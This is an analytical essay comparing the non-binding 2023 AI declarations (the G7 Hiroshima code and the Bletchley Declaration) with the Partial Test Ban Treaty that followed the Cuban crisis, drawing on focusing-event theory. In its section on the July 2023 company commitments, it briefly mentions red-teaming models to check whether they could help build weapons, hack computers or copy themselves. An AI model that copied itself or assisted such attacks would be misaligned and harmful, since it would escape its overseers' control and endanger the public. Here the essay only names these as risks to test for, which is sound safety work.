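# ChatGPT's release and the international AI declarations of 2023, compared with the Cuban crisis and the test ban

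## The two sequences and the terms needed to compare them

In 2023 governments agreed on two sets of international texts about advanced artificial intelligence, neither of which created legal obligations for states. Through the Hiroshima Process, the G7 group of rich democracies produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety. Both came within about a year of 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text in ordinary language.

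The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In August 1963, those two countries and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In both 1963 and 2023, rival powers agreed to a common text after a startling event, but only the treaty set limits that bind its parties under international law.

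### The two years in outline

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile bases in Cuba, and on 23 October President Kennedy signed the order for a naval blockade of the island. Allison (2022) recounts in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that Kennedy privately put the risk of nuclear war at between one in three and even. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced he would withdraw the missiles. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced a three-power meeting in Moscow on a test ban, which the powers had been negotiating, with interruptions, since 1955. On 20 June the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on a direct communications link between their leaders, the "hotline". The Moscow meeting opened on 15 July and produced a text in ten days. Ministers signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October, according to the U.S. Department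 of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*.

The AI sequence began with the launch of ChatGPT, which became a mass product over the winter of 2022–23. In May, OpenAI's chief executive told American lawmakers that regulation was essential. That same week, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and instructed their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) quoted the instruction, which called for discussions by the end of the year. The leaders welcomed the principles and the code on 30 October. Two days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the wider group agreed its declaration on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The G7 finished its full framework in December. No state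 took on a binding international obligation about advanced AI in those thirteen months.

### What ChatGPT was, and how fast it spread

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text piece by piece. The underlying technology predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to its launch post, OpenAI (2022) built the chatbot on a model from its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. It then trained the model further on sample conversations written by people who played both the user and the assistant. Next, people ranked alternative answers by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to score answers. Finally, it adjusted the chatbot so that its answers earned higher scores.

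ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and refuse some requests. It could also draft a letter or computer code from a one-line instruction. It also made things up. OpenAI's list of its limitations began with "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

For people who had not followed AI, ChatGPT was new largely because it was easy to access. Programmers could already use OpenAI's earlier models through a technical interface. ChatGPT needed only an account and a web browser, and it was free during what OpenAI called a research preview. Sam Altman, the company's co-founder and chief executive, modestly described it as an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's report at the time, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Within six months, ChatGPT had put AI on the agenda of heads of government.

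ChatGPT reached a million users in about five days, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT fastest growing app in history could revolutionize trading* (2023). The Swiss bank UBS estimated that it had 57 million users by the end of December and 100 million monthly users by the end of January. *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), from the Washington think tank ITIF, noted that TikTok had needed roughly nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years. UBS made its estimates from outside OpenAI, using data from the web-analytics firm Similarweb (Hu, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023). The exact growth curve is therefore uncertain, though an error of some tens of millions would hardly change the comparison with TikTok.

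These figures measure attention, not damage, so they leave open whether the release was a focusing event. Political scientists use that term for a sudden, rare event that reveals harm or possible greater harm, and that policymakers and the public learn of at the same time.

### Declarations, treaties and the steps between them

A treaty, in the broad sense used in international law, is a written agreement between states (or with international organisations) that the parties intend to create rights and duties under international law. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* warns that a text's title does not settle its legal force, which matters for both cases here. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between the United Kingdom and China, for example, is a treaty. The hotline agreement is called a "memorandum of understanding", yet it entered into force on the day of signature, and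 the State Department published it in its official treaty series.

Still, governments often choose the word "declaration" deliberately, to show that they are stating shared aims without accepting any obligation. The Bletchley text is a declaration of this kind. In it, governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans. It has no clause on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal. The version in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of "countries represented" and has no signatures, though people often say that countries "signed" it.

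A treaty on a serious matter usually passes through three stages, and the test ban illustrates each of them.

When a treaty requires ratification, as the test ban treaty did, states sign it first. Signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty's terms. It allows the state to go on to ratify, and in the meantime the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. In Moscow, the negotiators Andrei Gromyko, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham fixed the wording by initialling the text on 25 July, eleven days before foreign ministers signed it.

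Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound. The interval after signature gives a government time to win approval at home and to pass any laws it needs. The US Senate debated the test ban for almost three weeks and consented on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy then ratified it on 7 October. (The U.S. Department of State's *338. Editorial Note*, in its published diplomatic records, has the Senate doing the ratifying. This is a common shorthand, but under American law the Senate consents and the President ratifies.)

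A treaty enters into force when it becomes law between the states that have consented to it, and each treaty sets its own condition for this. The test ban required all three original parties to ratify it and deposit the formal documents, which they did on 10 October. If the US Senate had refused, the treaty would not have taken effect for anyone.

Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969) sets out the basic rules on complying with treaties and the consequences of breaking them. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform. Violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose is a "material breach", which can entitle the other parties to suspend or end the treaty. They can also demand reparation under the general law on state responsibility.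 The Convention is younger than the test ban, but it largely codified rules that states had come to accept through long practice.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty has five short articles, and none of them provides for a court or an inspectorate to enforce it. A government that tested in the atmosphere would have been accused of breaking the law and, more importantly, would have risked its rivals testing again too. A party may lawfully withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

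A government that ignores a declaration breaks no legal obligation, though it may face criticism and lose the trust of other governments. The nuclear powers had already tried this kind of non-binding restraint in a voluntary pause in testing, which the Soviet Union ended in 1961 with two days' notice. The political consequences can be serious, and a powerful state may fear them more than a legal claim that nobody can enforce. But a declaration leaves each government free to change its mind without a legal justification.

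### The dates and the count

The table counts days from 28 October 1962, when Khrushchev backed down, and from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Step | Date | Days elapsed | Legally binding on that date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After the Cuban crisis** | 28 October 1962 | 0 | |
| Hotline agreement signed and in force | 20 June 1963 | 235 | Yes |
| Test ban initialled | 25 July 1963 | 270 | No |
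| Test ban signed | 5 August 1963 | 281 | Not yet |
| Test ban in force | 10 October 1963 | 347 | Yes |
| **After ChatGPT's release** | 30 November 2022 | 0 | |
| G7 summit in Hiroshima | 20 May 2023 | 171 | No |
| G7 principles and code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | 334 | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 336 | No |
| Full G7 framework | 6 December 2023 | 371 | No |

Two of the AI events could be dated in more than one way. The Hiroshima summit ran from 19 to 21 May, and the count uses the date on the leaders' communiqué. For the full framework, the count uses the leaders' statement of 6 December, although the G7 digital ministers had endorsed the same package on 1 December, day 366 (G7, 2023).

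The three nuclear powers signed a treaty 281 days after their shock, 53 days sooner than the G7 leaders welcomed a voluntary code after theirs and 55 days sooner than the Bletchley meeting agreed its declaration. This first result is a little surprising because treaties are reputed to take longer than declarations. The hotline agreement came sooner still, and it was binding at once. Lack of time alone therefore does not explain why governments made no binding AI agreement in 2023.

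The margin deserves little weight because it depends on which events start and end the count. The test ban was signed on day 281 but did not bind anyone until day 347. The Bletchley Declaration came on day 336 of its own sequence, eleven days earlier than that.

The starting points also differ somewhat. By 28 October 1962 the whole world knew about the crisis, whereas on 30 November 2022 hardly anyone had heard of ChatGPT. If the AI count starts instead on 31 January 2023, when the chatbot had perhaps 100 million monthly users, the Bletchley Declaration falls on day 274, a week earlier in its sequence than the signing of the test ban.

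Counting from the first negotiations changes the comparison far more. The Soviet Union included an end to nuclear tests in its disarmament proposals of May 1955, so the test ban took over eight years from first proposal to signature. According to the State Department's account, those years of discussion narrowed the disagreements enough for a ten-day negotiation. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* traces the preliminary discussions of the hotline to 1954, and by early 1962 American and Soviet drafts already provided for rapid communication between heads of state. The months after the Cuban crisis were spent finishing work that was already well advanced.

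The AI texts had a shorter prehistory. The G7 ministers described the principles and the code as building on the 2019 AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies. The code came a little over four years after the OECD principles and 163 days after the Hiroshima communiqué.

In both cases, governments agreed on a text within a year of the event, and after the Cuban crisis the text also became law within that year. This timing does not show that the crisis caused the treaty or that ChatGPT caused the declarations. It also does not explain why the Soviet Union and its rivals, the United States and Britain, accepted a legal limit on their own weapons tests nine months after the crisis, while 28 countries and the European Union accepted no legal limit on AI eleven months after ChatGPT's release.

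## Whether ChatGPT's release was a focusing event

For forty years, political scientists have used the theory of focusing events to explain how a sudden event can push a government to act on a long-neglected problem. The two best-known versions of the theory define such an event differently, and ChatGPT's release fits one definition much better than the other.

### Kingdon's policy window

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, introduced the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his account as three streams of activity. In the problem stream, policymakers come to see some conditions as problems that need a response. In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions, often long before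 anyone in power wants one. The politics stream contains the national mood, the preferences of interest groups and the party balance in government.

These streams develop mostly independently. A policy window opens when somebody can connect a recognised problem to an available solution while the politics are favourable. Windows close quickly, so people promoting a proposal (Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs") keep it ready and wait for a problem that suits it.

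Worsening statistics or a failing programme can draw attention to a problem, but Kingdon thought such information often needs "a little push". The push might come from a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, an expensive imaging machine that came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine. People already had a vague sense of the problem, and the scanner gave them a concrete example of it.

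### Birkland's narrower definition

Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, his 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, wanted a concept that he could measure. His definition has five parts:

- The event is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- People can reasonably define it as harmful or as "revealing the possibility of future harms".
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable geographical area or "community of interest".
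- Policymakers and the public learn of the event virtually simultaneously.

Birkland called an event with these features a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will draw. In a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) acknowledged that the theory works only in retrospect. Researchers watch what happens after an event (over two years, in his own work) and then judge how focal it was. He also proposed dropping symbols and personal experience from the concept, arguing that neither happens at a definite time and place.

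Events that meet the definition have had very different results. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also draw public attention, but they seldom change policy, partly because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change the dominant issues in their field, and that interest groups often try to widen or contain the debate that follows.

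### The Cuban crisis against the criteria

The Cuban crisis easily meets most of the five criteria. It was sudden and rare, and it revealed the possibility of nuclear war. The missiles threatened a definable area, the part of the United States within their range, though a general war would have caused harm far beyond it.

The Cuban crisis is a weaker fit for Birkland's criterion that officials and the public learn of an event at the same time. The criterion matters to Birkland because officials struggle to contain an event that everyone discovers together. Kennedy learned of the missile sites on 16 October and told the public in a televised address on 22 October, so he and his advisers had six days to choose a response in private. But most legislators and foreign governments heard the news within hours of the public, so the exception covers only a small circle in Washington and the Soviet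 officials who had sent the missiles.

During the Cuban crisis, a Soviet missile crew shot down and killed one American pilot, but people were alarmed by the war they had narrowly avoided. A definition of a focusing event that required an actual disaster would therefore exclude the crisis as well as ChatGPT's release.

### ChatGPT against the criteria

ChatGPT's release was sudden for the public, and because OpenAI put the chatbot on the open web, government ministers could learn of it the same day as the public. The technical advances in generative AI surprised even some experts, according to *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024).

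It is more doubtful that the release was rare. Technology companies launch products all the time, and OpenAI had released other AI tools to the public before. The size of the response was rare, but counting that as a feature of the event is close to circular reasoning, since the theory uses the event to explain the response.

Birkland writes that political scientists mostly use the term "focusing event" for an unexpected event that the major actors in a field cannot plan in advance to gain an advantage. OpenAI, however, chose the date of its launch, and within six months its chief executive was advising American lawmakers on regulation. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) accept this difference and argue that a company can stage a focusing event, because a successful launch draws coverage and starts a public argument about what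 the technology means. They describe ChatGPT's launch as a carefully engineered spectacle. That seems overstated, given how modestly Altman introduced it, but OpenAI did control the timing, whereas an oil company does not choose when a spill happens.

ChatGPT's release fits the idea of a focusing event least well on harm, since it caused no deaths or physical damage. After a disaster, attention to a problem is usually negative, and this bad publicity does much to unsettle existing policy. But many people enjoyed ChatGPT, and in the review by Rauchfleisch and colleagues, most studies of Twitter posts from the months after the release found generally positive or neutral sentiment.

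### Whether possible harm is enough

Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal possible future harm, so defenders of the label can rely on that clause. Using the chatbot gave people some evidence of such harm. A teacher who watched it write a passable essay could see what would happen to homework, and a copywriter could see a threat to her income. Cheung lists fears about cheating, vulnerable people and mass job losses, and recalls the lawyer who used a chatbot and submitted a brief citing made-up cases. Writers come close to being a "community of interest" in Birkland's sense. The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike was partly about the use of AI in scriptwriting, and on Twitter people in writing occupations joined the discussion later than programmers and were more sceptical.

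This argument works for harms to jobs, schools and public information, but much less well for the catastrophic risks that governments discussed at Bletchley. A chatbot that invents a legal citation does not show that a later system could cause mass deaths. That conclusion requires an argument about how fast AI is improving, and experts disagreed about that argument in 2023. The photographs of Cuba also required interpretation, but once analysts had identified the missiles, people could see the danger without predicting how technology would progress.

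If any plausible story about future harm were enough, nearly every important invention would count as a focusing event, so the word "reasonably" has to narrow the definition. On that reading, ChatGPT's release revealed several ordinary harms, spread thinly over many groups, and gave some support to a disputed claim about an extreme harm.

A large rise in attention does not settle whether its cause was a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland, faced a similar problem in classifying COVID-19. They counted mentions of infectious diseases from 1995 to 2020 in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*, the transcript of debates in the US Congress. Mentions in both rose greatly with the pandemic. They nevertheless concluded that it was not a focusing event in the classic sense, because experts had expected a pandemic, its harm was not concentrated in a particular place,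 and it unfolded over a long period.

Their paper also describes an intermediate type. The 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic were tracked through case counts, which are ordinary indicators, but the counts rose so fast that they affected politics much as a sudden shock would. ChatGPT's user numbers followed a similar pattern in the winter of 2022–23.

Kingdon's idea of a symbol probably fits best. Reporting on AI had been growing since about 2014, and by 2022 many people had a vague sense that the technology mattered. ChatGPT gave them something to try for themselves. People can decide for themselves what a symbol stands for, and legislators did so differently. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that, in debates in four legislatures, American speakers emphasised defence, Singaporean speakers economic innovation and the workforce, and members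 of the European Parliament ethical governance. Swiss legislators said little about AI and spoke mostly about regulating it.

Birkland later argued that large disasters can also become symbols, with advocates supplying their meaning. Something like this happened after the Cuban crisis. A ban on nuclear tests would not have kept missiles out of Cuba, so the crisis did not by itself suggest one. The hotline was a much more direct response, because the crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between Washington and Moscow. Politicians linked the test ban to the fear of war because the ban had already been proposed.

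By Kingdon's theory, it therefore matters which solutions were ready when each window opened. In 1963 a long-discussed treaty was ready, and in 2023 the OECD's voluntary principles were. Even if the AI window had been wider, the most readily available solution would still have been non-binding. The same reasoning underlies advice from Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, that governments should give their AI safety institutes formal crisis powers, and define the conditions that would trigger them, before a crisis comes. Kingdon based his account on domestic American politics, however, and windows for international agreements are rarer because they require favourable politics in several countries at once.

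### How much attention rose

The evidence that attention rose is strong, and it comes from several independent kinds of source.

News coverage grew fastest. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published from six months before the launch to six months after it. Coverage rose tenfold from a level that was already high by historical standards. They used software to classify the situation described in each of about 49,000 sentences on AI, such as a warning, and found that writers increasingly linked AI with danger and quoted experts and political leaders more.

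The tenfold figure may be somewhat too high because Ryazanov and colleagues found their articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. They judged this and other possible biases too small to undermine the results, and only a very large bias could produce a tenfold difference by itself. They do not claim that the launch caused the changes in language.

Search data point the same way. Ryazanov and colleagues report that Google searches surged immediately after the launch to levels "several orders of magnitude" above those of the year before. Their source, Google Trends, shows interest only relative to its own peak, on a scale from 0 to 100. That scale can show a steep jump, but it is too coarse to establish an increase that large.

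Suter and colleagues traced speech about AI in the four legislatures from 2014 to 2024, using software to find patterns and then reading passages closely. Discussion rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, mainly because speakers raised ethics and regulation. This is the most useful evidence on attention here, since legislators are much closer to policy than newspaper readers. But legislators do not negotiate declarations, and many of them speak about whatever is already in the news.

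In a smaller and more detailed study, *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, 74 of which were really about it. Three readers sorted these by hand. The number of articles rose markedly from January 2023, with the largest increase among pieces about near-term risks such as bias and lost jobs. Over the whole period, 31 articles argued mainly about near-term risk, 11 about long-term or existential risk, and 32 made no central argument about risk.

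Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles and politicians wrote 14, although the study's breakdown by type of risk covers only 12 of the politicians' articles. No politician wrote about long-term risk, and nine of those 12 articles contained no core argument about any kind of risk. If Swedish politicians felt alarm after ChatGPT's release, they did not express it on the opinion pages. Sweden is a small country whose debate depends partly on EU rules, so we cannot infer from this what leaders in Britain or Japan thought.

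Discussion can also increase without its content changing much. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from a German centre for internet research, reports a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer of parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024. The Parliament's narratives about AI stayed largely the same even after ChatGPT's release. They held that AI has great potential and that institutions can govern it through coordinated rules. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the Parliament already had a problem and a solution before the chatbot appeared. Suter and colleagues measured more discussion in the same institution. The two results are compatible if members said familiar things more often.

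### What governments noticed before ChatGPT

In the years before ChatGPT's release, the events and statistics cited in US federal strategy documents on AI overwhelmingly concerned economic benefits and geopolitical competition. The documents gave minimal attention to events or statistics about social and ethical harm. These findings come from Schiff (2023), *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, which coded the problems, solutions, statistics and focusing events mentioned in 63 documents published between 2016 and 2020.

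Many of the documents mentioned ethics in general terms, but these statements often did not lead to specific proposals. Most of the concrete recommendations called for expert participation rather than a role for the public. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, call this kind of arrangement a "policy monopoly", in which a settled group controls both how an issue is defined and who has access to the institutions that handle it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) presents their theory as a remedy for a weakness in Kingdon's, which does not easily explain why policy so often stays the same for long periods. According to Baumgartner and Jones, policy changes abruptly when the monopoly breaks down.

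ChatGPT brought ethics and regulation into legislative debate on a new scale, which looks like the start of a breakdown. But the comparison with Schiff's documents is loose, because executive agencies' strategies and legislators' speeches serve different purposes. American legislators also still emphasised defence after 2022.

### Who gained from the attention

In Britain, the attention appears to have changed policy. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the prominent AI releases of late 2022 and early 2023 produced a sense of crisis and talk of an "existential" threat to humanity, and that the government changed its approach to governing AI in response. In late 2023 it set up a public body to work on AI safety. Cheung studies the role of ideas in policy and gives weight to how people described the threat as well as to the technology. On this account, a perceived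 crisis was enough to change one government's policy without an actual disaster.

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, treat the launch of ChatGPT and the spread of generative AI as a focusing event whose main effect was to speed up the concentration of power in large technology companies. They add a technology stream to Kingdon's three and argue that these firms now have influence in all four. A company that builds the leading models can help define the problem, offer technical solutions and lobby the politicians who choose among them. In a 2026 feature by the National University of Singapore, Taeihagh called such firms "super policy entrepreneurs". He also said that governments are far from passive and that public opposition can still block what the companies want.

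Lobbying also grew. Public Citizen, an American campaign group that favours tighter regulation, reports in *Generative Influence* that the number of AI lobbyists on Capitol Hill rose by nearly 170 per cent over three years. The count covers non-profit organisations as well as companies. The increase fits Birkland's finding that groups mobilise after a focusing event, but the industry's rapid commercial growth could also explain it.

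If Khanal and colleagues are right, attention to ChatGPT did not have to lead to strict rules. The Exxon Valdez spill weakened the oil industry politically, at least for a time, but ChatGPT's popularity strengthened OpenAI, and governments that wanted to understand AI turned to AI companies for help.

### The release, GPT-4 and the two public warnings

Three later events make it harder to isolate the effect of ChatGPT's release. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably more capable model. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks, asked AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement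 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AI researchers and company leaders signed both texts.

Most studies of attention "after ChatGPT" include some or all of these events.

| Study | Material | End of the period studied | GPT-4 and pause letter included? | Extinction statement included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | 3.8 million tweets | 1 February 2023 | No | No |
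| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 news articles | 31 May 2023 | Yes | Last two days only |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 74 Swedish opinion articles | 25 October 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Suter and colleagues | Speech in four legislatures | 2024 | Yes | Yes |

Only the Twitter study isolates the release. It covers 3.8 million posts by 1.6 million users in 117 countries over nine weeks, before GPT-4 and before either warning. ChatGPT also reached an estimated 100 million users in those weeks. The release alone was clearly enough to win the public's attention, but Twitter posts cannot show whether it was enough to win the attention of governments.

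The posts became more critical over those weeks, before any open letter appeared. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute most of this change to sceptics who joined the discussion late, and little of it to early enthusiasts who changed their minds. The argument about extreme risk had also begun before the letter. On 18 February 2023 the Swedish newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* published an article that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and described techniques like ChatGPT's as a small step from human-level AI. The famous people who signed the letter and the statement were repeating a worry that others had already voiced.

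The letter still seems to have changed the debate. Bruinsma and colleagues observe that since its publication much media attention has gone to long-term risks and human extinction. Other researchers objected at once. In a statement co-written by Timnit Gebru, the DAIR Institute, which works on the social effects of AI, asked for attention to concrete, present harms instead. Both sides wanted governments to act, but they disagreed about the problem that ChatGPT had revealed.

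The extinction statement of 30 May cannot have prompted the G7 leaders to call for work on generative AI, because they did so ten days earlier, on 20 May. The statement could have influenced the British summit, which the government announced on 7 June. Wired-Gov's *AI governance must balance creativity with sensitivity* (2023) noted at the time that industry leaders had signed the statement just as the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was about to discuss international AI regulation with President Biden. This shows only that the events were close together, and Sunak's staff may well have planned the summit announcement before the statement appeared.

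The two projects also differed in wording. The G7 instruction referred to generative AI, which millions of people were by then using. The Bletchley meeting took up frontier AI and its most severe risks, which were much closer to the concerns of the letter and the statement. This difference suggests that ChatGPT's release mattered more for Hiroshima, and the chain of later events more for Bletchley. The evidence is weak, because officials choose their words for many reasons and the British government had its own interest in a subject on which it could lead. Ulnicane's *Governance fix* examines both projects, along with OECD reports, and traces the controversies over generative AI back to ChatGPT's launch.

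It may be a mistake to look for a single cause. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, which open instead as experience of a problem accumulates. By this reasoning, the release, GPT-4 and the warnings opened a window together, and none of them would have done so alone. The release also created much of the audience for the later events, since a letter about GPT-4 would have meant little to people who had never used a chatbot.

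GPT-4 did not depend on ChatGPT's success, since OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022. If the company had never released ChatGPT, the public might have first used a more capable chatbot in the spring of 2023, and governments might have reacted in much the same way a few months later. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E provides limited evidence of how much depended on public use of a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and colleagues note that it also had a public release in 2022 but attracted considerably less discussion.

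Better evidence would separate the fifteen weeks between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 from the months that followed. Weekly counts of parliamentary speech about AI could do this. A surge in January and February 2023 would favour ChatGPT's release, while counts that stayed flat until late March would favour GPT-4 and the letter. Government papers would be better still. Japan took over the G7 presidency in January 2023, and its drafts for the Hiroshima summit would show whether generative AI was on the agenda before GPT-4's release on 14 March. The most important British papers are from the two weeks before 7 June. Any plan for a summit that predates 30 May would rule out the extinction statement as a cause in Britain too.

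## From ChatGPT to the Hiroshima Process and the Bletchley Declaration

The G7's digital ministers took up AI in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023, three weeks before the group's leaders met in Hiroshima. A Japanese report carried by The Spokesman-Review described a joint statement promoting "responsible AI" and a plan to align technical standards and risk assessment across countries. The ministers also agreed on five principles for new technologies: the rule of law, human rights, due process, democracy and the use of opportunities for innovation. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they stressed that technology companies should behave responsibly. Because they met more than six weeks after GPT-4's release, it is unclear from their agenda whether ChatGPT alone would have led them to discuss AI. But by May the leaders could give instructions to ministers who already knew the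 subject.

### The leaders' instruction

In their communiqué of 20 May, the G7 leaders asked the new working group only to hold discussions, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international public-private body. They suggested governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use as topics (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting*, 2023). The instruction did not call for a code of conduct or mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems. The Japan Times (2023) linked the decision to the spread of tools like ChatGPT and gave lost jobs and fake news as examples of the risks.

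OECD staff drafted the background report in July and August from material that the G7 members supplied through the working group. According to the G7 ministers, the members' main concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. The ministers later described the report as an input to the discussions on the principles and the code, which suggests that the OECD supplied analysis and governments drafted the commitments. The G7 statements do not name the people who wrote the code, who were most likely national officials in the working group, under the Japanese presidency.

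### The American companies' commitments

In May 2023 the White House called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, accepted eight voluntary commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets them out in full.

The companies promised to test major new models before release, partly with outside experts. Their main method would be red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. The testers would check, among other things, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it could copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about dangers with one another and with governments, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers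 a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it. The other four commitments covered public reports on each model, ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, research on harms such as discrimination, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight, but their text gave no outside body the right to inspect a model.

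The commitments were also narrow in scope. Those that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others then on release, so they did not apply to the models behind ChatGPT in July 2023. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

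From the start, the US government wanted an international version of the commitments, and it promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Its fact sheet, copied in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists 20 governments it had already consulted, including the other six G7 members. The government also hoped the commitments would support Japan's work in the G7 and the coming British summit. It repeated this in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), when IBM, Nvidia and six other firms joined in September.

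### From ten principles to a code

The G7 digital ministers met by video for one hour on 7 September, seven weeks after the American announcement. Ministers from the seven countries and the EU endorsed the OECD report, agreed to develop a code of conduct and approved a list of ten possible principles for developers. It is very unlikely that they negotiated the wording on the call. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications described the meeting as a discussion of the working group's interim results.

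Eight of the list's ten items had a counterpart among the American commitments of July, all but those on risk-management policies and technical standards. The ministers added that they would keep considering copyright and data protection, which became an eleventh principle by 30 October.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has the same eleven headings as the final principles. Most of its eight pages are more detailed guidance under each heading.

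| | What developers should do under the G7 code | Nearest company commitment of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, with internal and external testing | Internal and external red-teaming |
| 2 | Find and fix weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| 3 | Publish a system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | Public reports on the same matters |
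| 4 | Share information and report incidents to companies, governments and researchers | Information sharing among companies and governments |
| 5 | Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management | None |
| 6 | Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders | Protection of unreleased model weights |
| 7 | Help users identify AI-generated content, where technically feasible | Watermarks or records of origin for sound and images |
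| 8 | Prioritise research on societal, safety and security risks | Research on societal risks |
| 9 | Prioritise AI for problems such as climate, health and education | AI for society's greatest challenges |
| 10 | Help develop technical standards and adopt them where appropriate | None of its own, though two commitments mention standards |
| 11 | Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | None |

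The two texts share whole phrases. Both tell developers to examine a system's hacking abilities, "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". Both describe the danger that AI could "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development. Their passages on insider threats set the same standard of protection, the one that companies apply to their most valuable trade secrets. The code also refers to "organizations making these commitments", which is odd in a list of recommendations and seems left over from a text written for companies to accept. Given this overlap, the G7 drafters must have worked from the American text or from a common source. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, from Inflection AI, one of the companies that had made the July commitments, says that the code builds on them.

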